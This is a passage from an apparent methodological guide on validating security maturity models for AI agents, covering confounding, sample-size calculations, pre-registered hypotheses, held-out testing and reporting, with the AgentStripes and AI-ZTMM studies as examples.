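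A company's size can reverse the apparent effect of its level, as in this invented example:

| Companies with an incident in a year | Initial | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Small companies | 40 of 800 (5%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| Large companies | 40 of 200 (20%) | 96 of 800 (12%) |
| All companies | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 102 of 1,000 (10.2%) |

Advanced companies do better in both size groups but worse overall, because most of them are large and large companies have more incidents. The researcher should compare companies of similar size.

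Attractiveness to attackers is harder to measure. A small payment company may receive far more hostile email than a large furniture maker. If the researcher can count attempts, the share that succeed is a better outcome measure than the number of incidents.

Better detection is part of what a higher level means, so comparing similar companies can't remove the bias it creates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 Initial companies have an incident and 40 of those notice it, while 50 of 1,000 Advanced companies have one and 45 notice. The records will show 45 incidents at Advanced companies and 40 at Initial ones, although Advanced companies actually had half as many. One remedy is for the researcher to send every company the same harmless test messages, with its permission, and record which ones succeed.

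The researcher should also rate companies first and count incidents afterwards. A company that suffers an attack in March may install new controls and reach Advanced by December. If the researcher rates it in December and counts the whole year's incidents, the March attack will count as an attack on an Advanced company.

Following the same companies for several years controls for some of the differences between them, but attacks also change during that time. Suppose the yearly incident rate falls from 10% to 6% in companies that move up a level and from 10% to 8% in companies that stay at the same level. Only the extra fall of 2 percentage points could be due to the higher level.

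Expert opinions are easier to collect than incident data, but they don't show whether higher levels mean fewer successful attacks. Naik and colleagues cite a framework called CLEAR, whose combined score for agents had a correlation of 0.83 with 15 company specialists' ratings of readiness for deployment, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This suggests that CLEAR measures what specialists look for, but the specialists could be wrong about which agents are secure.

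For now, researchers studying AI agents might not find enough organisations at different levels to compare. Telukunta and colleagues placed all 35 deployments they scored in the lowest band of their maturity model, so researchers could not learn anything about the higher bands by analysing incidents in that group. Telukunta and colleagues also warn that public records overrepresent spectacular failures and miss silent ones. Researchers would need to seek out organisations at higher levels instead of taking whichever are easiest to find.

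### How many trials or organisations are enough

A study that is too small can miss a real difference. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and *p* is their average, the number needed in each group at the usual 5% significance level is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

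Suppose attacks succeed 30% of the time at Initial and 20% at Advanced. The formula's numerator is (1.200 + 0.512)², or 2.93, and its denominator is 0.1², or 0.01, so the researcher needs about 293 independent trials at each level.

| Comparison | Number needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% against 20% of attacks succeed | About 293 trials |
| 25% against 20% of attacks succeed | About 1,094 trials |
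| 10% against 5% of organisations have an incident in a year | About 435 organisations |
| 2% against 1% of organisations have an incident in a year | About 2,319 organisations |

A tester can run a few hundred trials on one agent in a short time. It takes far more work to find 435 organisations at Initial and another 435 at Advanced, rate them all and follow them for a year. If only serious incidents count, and these are rare, a single developer may be unable to run the study. An insurer or regulator is better placed to do it.

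These numbers assume independent trials. If each attack is run three times and the results of those runs have a correlation of 0.8, the researcher needs 2.6 times as many trials, or about 762 per level instead of 293. For the same number of trials, it is usually better to test many wordings once each than to repeat a few. With an adaptive attacker, the independent unit is closer to a whole campaign than to a single message, so thousands of messages may count as only a few independent trials.

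A maturity model with four levels also needs three comparisons between neighbouring levels, which makes it more likely that at least one will show a false difference by chance. A simple correction is to divide the 5% significance level by three. The first comparison in the table then needs about 391 trials per level instead of 293.

### The AgentStripes hypotheses as a test plan

Naik and colleagues have written five hypotheses for a future study of AgentStripes and described which results would count for and against each. They say any claim that a higher level means fewer failures is unsupported until someone carries out that study, which no one has done.

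| | Prediction | Smallest effect that matters, or special rule |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Among agents that do similar tasks, those with higher scores fail less often when tools or networks break | Rank correlation of 0.3 in strength |
| H2 | Agents that fail the safety gate commit more violations under attack than agents with similar scores that pass it | 10 percentage points |
| H3 | Independent assessors agree more on ratings supported by runs or stronger evidence than on those supported by documents or code | Difference of 0.10 in Krippendorff's alpha |
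| H4 | The ranking of agents by score stays stable when the weights and evidence credits change | Supported if the rank correlation is at least 0.9 in the 5th percentile of the variations; refuted if it is below 0.8 |
| H5 | Most agents held back by a gate have a harmful weakness that their score doesn't reveal | Supported if the 95% interval for their share is above 50%; refuted if it is below 50% |

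For H1 to H3, a result supports the hypothesis if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in the predicted direction and the estimate is at least the smallest effect that matters. It refutes the hypothesis if the whole interval contains only effects too small to matter, or if the whole interval points the other way. Anything else is inconclusive. These invented results for H2 show how the rule works:

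| Extra violations among agents that fail the gate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 5 to 23 | Supported |
| 8 points | 1 to 15 | Inconclusive, because the estimate is below 10 |
| 12 points | −2 to 26 | Inconclusive, because the interval includes zero |
| 2 points | −3 to 7 | Refuted, because any difference is too small to matter |
| −12 points | −20 to −4 | Refuted, because the difference points the other way |

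The fourth row, which sets the smallest effect that matters, is the most useful part of the plan. Without it, a developer can always say that a larger study would have found the benefit.

Under this rule, if the true difference is exactly 10 points, random error will put the estimate below 10 about half the time, however large the study is. A study with 293 independent trials per group would then have only about a 50% chance of supporting H2, even though it has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between success rates of 30% and 20%. If the true success rate is the same in both groups, at about 25%, the same study has roughly a 60% chance of refuting H2. H2 also concerns agents in general, so the researcher needs to test many different agents on each side of the gate, not just run more attacks on a few.

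Testing H1 with 80% power to detect a rank correlation of 0.3 requires about 85 to 90 agents. With 30 agents, the confidence interval around an estimate of that size would reach about 0.6 at one end and slightly past zero at the other, so the result would be inconclusive.

Only H2 is directly about attacks. H1 concerns broken tools and networks, so it could be true of a reliable agent that follows malicious instructions in every email. H3 and H4 concern how dependable the ratings and rankings are. H2 covers only the safety gate, so even strong support for it would not show whether an agent at level 6 resists attacks better than one at level 4.

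H5 lacks a comparison group. If 21 of 30 agents held back by a gate had a harmful weakness, the interval would run from 52% to 83% and support the hypothesis. But if 70% of the agents that passed had one too, the gate would be no better than a random choice. Naik and colleagues also plan to estimate how often each gate stops a safe agent and how often it lets an unsafe one through. A buyer should give those error rates more weight than the result for H5.

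## Keeping the test separate from the design, and repeating it as agents change

Naik and colleagues plan to test their hypotheses on agents they have not yet assessed. The 30 agents in their first study can't confirm the rules of AgentStripes, because the developers changed those rules after seeing the agents' results. Those 30 agents are a development sample, meaning cases used while the rules are still changing. A held-out sample consists of cases set aside until the rules are fixed.

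### Why a tuned model looks better than it is

A developer who adjusts a rule until it fits a set of cases also fits it to chance features of that set. Suppose attack tests have shown that 15 of 30 agents are easy to trick, and a developer wants a gate that identifies them. The developer tries 20 versions, each of which is right only half the time, as guessing would be. An average version gets 15 agents right, but the best one will get about 20 right if the versions' errors are independent. On 30 new agents, that version would get only about 15 right.

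Twenty versions is not many, since three options for each of three settings make 27. Developers can also tune a model without meaning to, for example by rewording a definition because one agent's rating looked odd.

In the first run of the AgentStripes study, the software recognised only 14 of the 30 repositories as agents. The developers repaired the software, and it then recognised all 30. That result shows only that the software works on the repositories used to repair it.

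### One rule that moved eleven levels

Naik and colleagues wrote and dated their criteria for choosing agents before they searched for any, but they revised the software three times after seeing results, and then revised the rules. They report how many agents were at each level before and after.

| Rules | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rules | 0 | 26 | 4 |
| Final rules, except that gates ignore controls nobody could assess | 1 | 25 | 4 |
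| Final rules | 9 | 20 | 1 |

Most of the change comes from the rule on missing evidence. If the judges could not assess a control, the earlier rules left it out of the gate, while the final rules count it as failed in the headline level. This rule alone changes the headline level of 11 agents.

A rule chosen after the results are known needs a test on other agents. The new rule did not favor the agents, since it lowered their levels, and it makes sense that missing evidence should not earn a level. But someone who had seen the same results could also have defended the earlier rule.

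Naik and colleagues later specified nine more amendments but left them for the next version, to avoid tuning the model further on the same sample. They calculated the effects of those they could apply to the stored ratings. If most gate controls needed evidence from code or better, 21 agents would be at level 0, 9 at level 1 and none at level 2. The same ratings can therefore put 0, 9 or 21 of the 30 agents at the bottom level, depending on which defensible rules the developer picks.

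### How to keep the test separate

The first remedy is to freeze a version before testing it. The developer can publish a digest of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Naik and colleagues did this for their software, but only after seeing the results. Readers can use the digests to check which software produced the results, but not whether the developers settled the rules beforehand.

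The second is to register the analysis by depositing a dated plan with a third party before the assessments begin. The plan should state the version being tested, how cases will be chosen, the main result and the outcome that would count as failure. It should also settle routine questions such as how to treat missing evidence, a choice that mattered more in AgentStripes than all the scoring weights. The developer can still run other analyses later, but has to label them as unplanned.

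The third is a held-out sample. Naik and colleagues propose to build theirs by listing every public repository that meets set conditions, such as a change within the past year, and drawing at random from the list if it is too long. No condition may involve a control that the maturity model rates, and identical copies count once. A developer should go further and keep near-copies together in one sample, either development or held-out, because a held-out agent built from the same template as a development agent is hardly new.

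A held-out sample works only once for a given fault. If the developer looks at the results and changes a rule to improve them, those cases become development cases.

The fourth is to bring in assessors who did not build the model. In the proposed study, the people who measure attacks and failures would not see the agents' levels, because a tester who knows that an agent is at level 6 might give up on an attack sooner.

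Outside assessors and new cases cost money, but freezing a version and registering a plan cost almost nothing, so even a team of two has little reason to skip those two steps.

### An order of work for a small team

A hypothetical team of three has drafted a maturity model with 20 controls and four levels to help companies plan how to improve their agents' security. The team has found 12 willing experts, 16 companies and 24 recorded attacks. It first sets aside 8 of the experts, 10 of the companies and 12 of the attacks for testing.

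| Step | Material | What sends the draft back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Desk check and practice coding | Threat list, 12 development attacks | A threat with no control, or a control with only a circular link |
| 2. Expert discussion | 4 experts | An objection the team can't answer |
| 3. Two assessors rate the same evidence | 6 development companies | Disagreement about the same gate control at two companies |
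| 4. Pilot | 3 of those companies | A question that assessors had to explain at two of them |
| 5. Fix the version and register the plan | – | – |
| 6. Independent expert ratings | 8 new experts | Fewer than 7 call a control relevant |
| 7. Case testing | 12 held-out attacks | Two attacks with no relevant control at any stage |
| 8. Agreement on levels | 10 held-out companies | Different levels at three or more |
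| 9. Attack tests | One agent, set up at each level | Attacks succeed as often at one level as at the level below |

The steps that take little work come first because they remove faults that would waste the effort spent on a larger one. Attack tests come last because any change to the levels would mean repeating them.

The limits are invented. A team with so little material can catch serious faults but can't prove that the model is good. For example, if assessors would agree on the level of only 60% of all companies, the draft would still pass step 8 about 17% of the time.

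The team can fix a fault and carry on until step 5. After that, any fix creates a new version of the model, and the part that failed needs to be tested on new material. Suppose step 7 shows that the model has no check on what agents store in memory. Adding one will raise coverage of the 12 held-out attacks, but only because the team has seen them. The team could plan for this by testing on six of the attacks first and keeping the other six for a second attempt.

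### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Repeat | Usually still valid |
|---|---|---|
| New control | Desk check, expert ratings, case coding and assessor agreement for that control; level agreement and attack tests if it can change a level | Ratings of the other controls |
| Moved threshold | Calculation of every level from the stored ratings, then agreement on levels and attack tests | Desk check, relevance ratings, coverage of the whole model |
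| Reworded level | Blind sorting task, new assessments by two assessors, and attack tests if the requirements changed | Links between controls and threats |

A program can recalculate the levels in seconds after a threshold moves, but new wording takes more work because someone has to look at the evidence again. Naik and colleagues ran into this problem with two amendments that redefine a rating of 2, one for separating untrusted input from instructions and one for making failures visible. The judges' stored explanations don't show which safeguard earned each 2, so nobody can convert the old ratings. The developers could calculate only the largest possible effect, which was a change in one agent's level. Assessors can make later revisions much easier by recording the exact safeguard behind each rating.

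New wording also has to reach the people or models who apply it. The AgentStripes judges never received the rule on safeguards that are off by default, so their ratings don't test that rule.

### When a result or a validation expires

An agent's level and the evidence for the maturity model expire for different reasons.

| Event | The agent's level | Evidence about the maturity model |
|---|---|---|
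| New release of the agent | Needs a new assessment | Mostly stands |
| Different language model behind the agent | Ratings based on runs need new runs | Attack tests need repeating |
| New type of attack | May now be misleading | Coverage and attack tests need an update |
| New threat list | Stands under the old version of the maturity model | Desk check needs repeating |

Under AgentStripes, a level applies only to the exact release that the assessor examined, and it lapses when the next release comes out. Ratings supported by runs also lapse if they depend on a model endpoint and that endpoint changes. A model endpoint is the address through which a provider supplies a language model. Anyone who wants to reuse a result older than twelve months has to reassess the agent first.

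These rules are sensible but demanding. A developer who releases a new version every week would need 52 assessments a year to keep its maturity level current, which would be affordable with language models as assessors but not with human experts. For a low-stakes decision, a buyer might reasonably accept an older result that is clearly dated and comes with a list of what has changed since.

Endpoints are easy to overlook because a provider can replace the language model behind an unchanged name. This happened to the AgentStripes judges. The study files recorded only the name "sonnet", so the developers later had to search the transcripts to find out which model had answered. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had written 87 of the 90 main sets of answers, and Claude Sonnet 5 the other three. A study that uses language models as assessors should record the exact version for every answer and measure agreement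 again when it changes.

The reporting rules have no trigger for new attacks. If neither the release nor the endpoint changes, an agent can keep its level for up to a year after someone publishes an attack that defeats one of its safeguards. A developer could add a rule that a demonstrated attack suspends the rating of the affected control until someone retests it.

Threat lists change quickly too. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists new ATLAS techniques, such as stealing data through an agent's own tools. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes the October 2026 release of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. That release added techniques that target or use AI. Anyone maintaining a maturity model that leaves ordinary security to another framework, as AI-ZTMM does, has to follow both ATLAS and ATT&CK.

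After each monthly ATLAS release, the team can check whether each new technique has a relevant control and revise the model only if a technique lacks one. Repeating the full validation every month would be unrealistic. MITRE (2026) has added a filter to ATLAS that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which helps the team decide what to check first.

### New attacks as a fresh test

The developer can also use new attacks as held-out cases, because nobody can tune a model on an attack that hasn't happened yet. The procedure is the same as for any case test, using the old version of the model, the old coding rules and, ideally, new coders.

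The test should go by when an attack became public, not when it entered the catalogue. Mok and colleagues took their cases from ATLAS on 30 June 2026, the month of their last expert session, and published AI-ZTMM on 17 August. They could have revised the model until then, so the strictest test would use only attacks that became public after 17 August.

MITRE's July release of ATLAS added five cases, which are too early for the strictest test and too few for any other. Mok and colleagues kept 38 of 63 cases. At that rate, about three of the five would qualify, with about 17 stages to code. If the true combined coverage of AI-ZTMM and CISA's model were still 84%, and the correlation within cases still 0.2, the margin of error would be about 24 percentage points with three cases and about 9 with 20. At five new cases a month, collecting 20 qualifying cases would take about seven months.

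Coverage may be lower on the new cases either because the developers tuned the model to the old ones or because attackers have changed their methods. The ATLAS data file lists a creation date for every technique, which helps distinguish the two explanations. If most of the missed stages use techniques that were already in ATLAS when the developers finalized the model, tuning is the more likely explanation. If most use techniques that MITRE added later, the model is probably out of date.

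### What a validation report should disclose

An outsider needs enough detail to repeat the test, or at least to see where it could have gone wrong. A validation report should therefore include:

- the version of the maturity model, the date of the test, and the use of the levels that the test is meant to support;
- who built the model, who tested it, and whether they had worked together;
- how the testers chose the cases, and which ones they left out and why;
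- the registered plan, and every departure from it;
- every change made after someone had seen results, with the results before and after;
- the individual ratings, including missing ones, and the results for controls that failed;
- the events that would make the results out of date.

AgentStripes does well on most of these points. Naik and colleagues list where the study departed from its specification, and explain that they excluded one eligible agent because of a decision in an earlier pilot, not because of their criteria. They require each assessment to report the range, the versions of the method and the judges, the strength of the evidence, and whether the assessor was the developer, a user or an independent party. It must also record any manual change to a result, who made it and why.

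Reporting the numbers from each stage of a study helps outsiders catch mistakes. Le checked an earlier research summary before building on it and found all 49 of its references correct. But the summary reported that 200 records were screened, 150 excluded and 50 included. That would mean no study was rejected after being read in full, which almost never happens, so Le did not use the figures. Le also tells researchers to publish their complete search records, and admits that the guide's own record is not yet public.

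Disclosure is most useful for the parts of a study that most affect the result. Naik and colleagues have published their ratings and scoring program, so anyone can recalculate the levels. But outsiders have to ask them for the program that chose which files the judges saw, and the choice of files is the most likely reason that half the levels changed in one of their comparisons.
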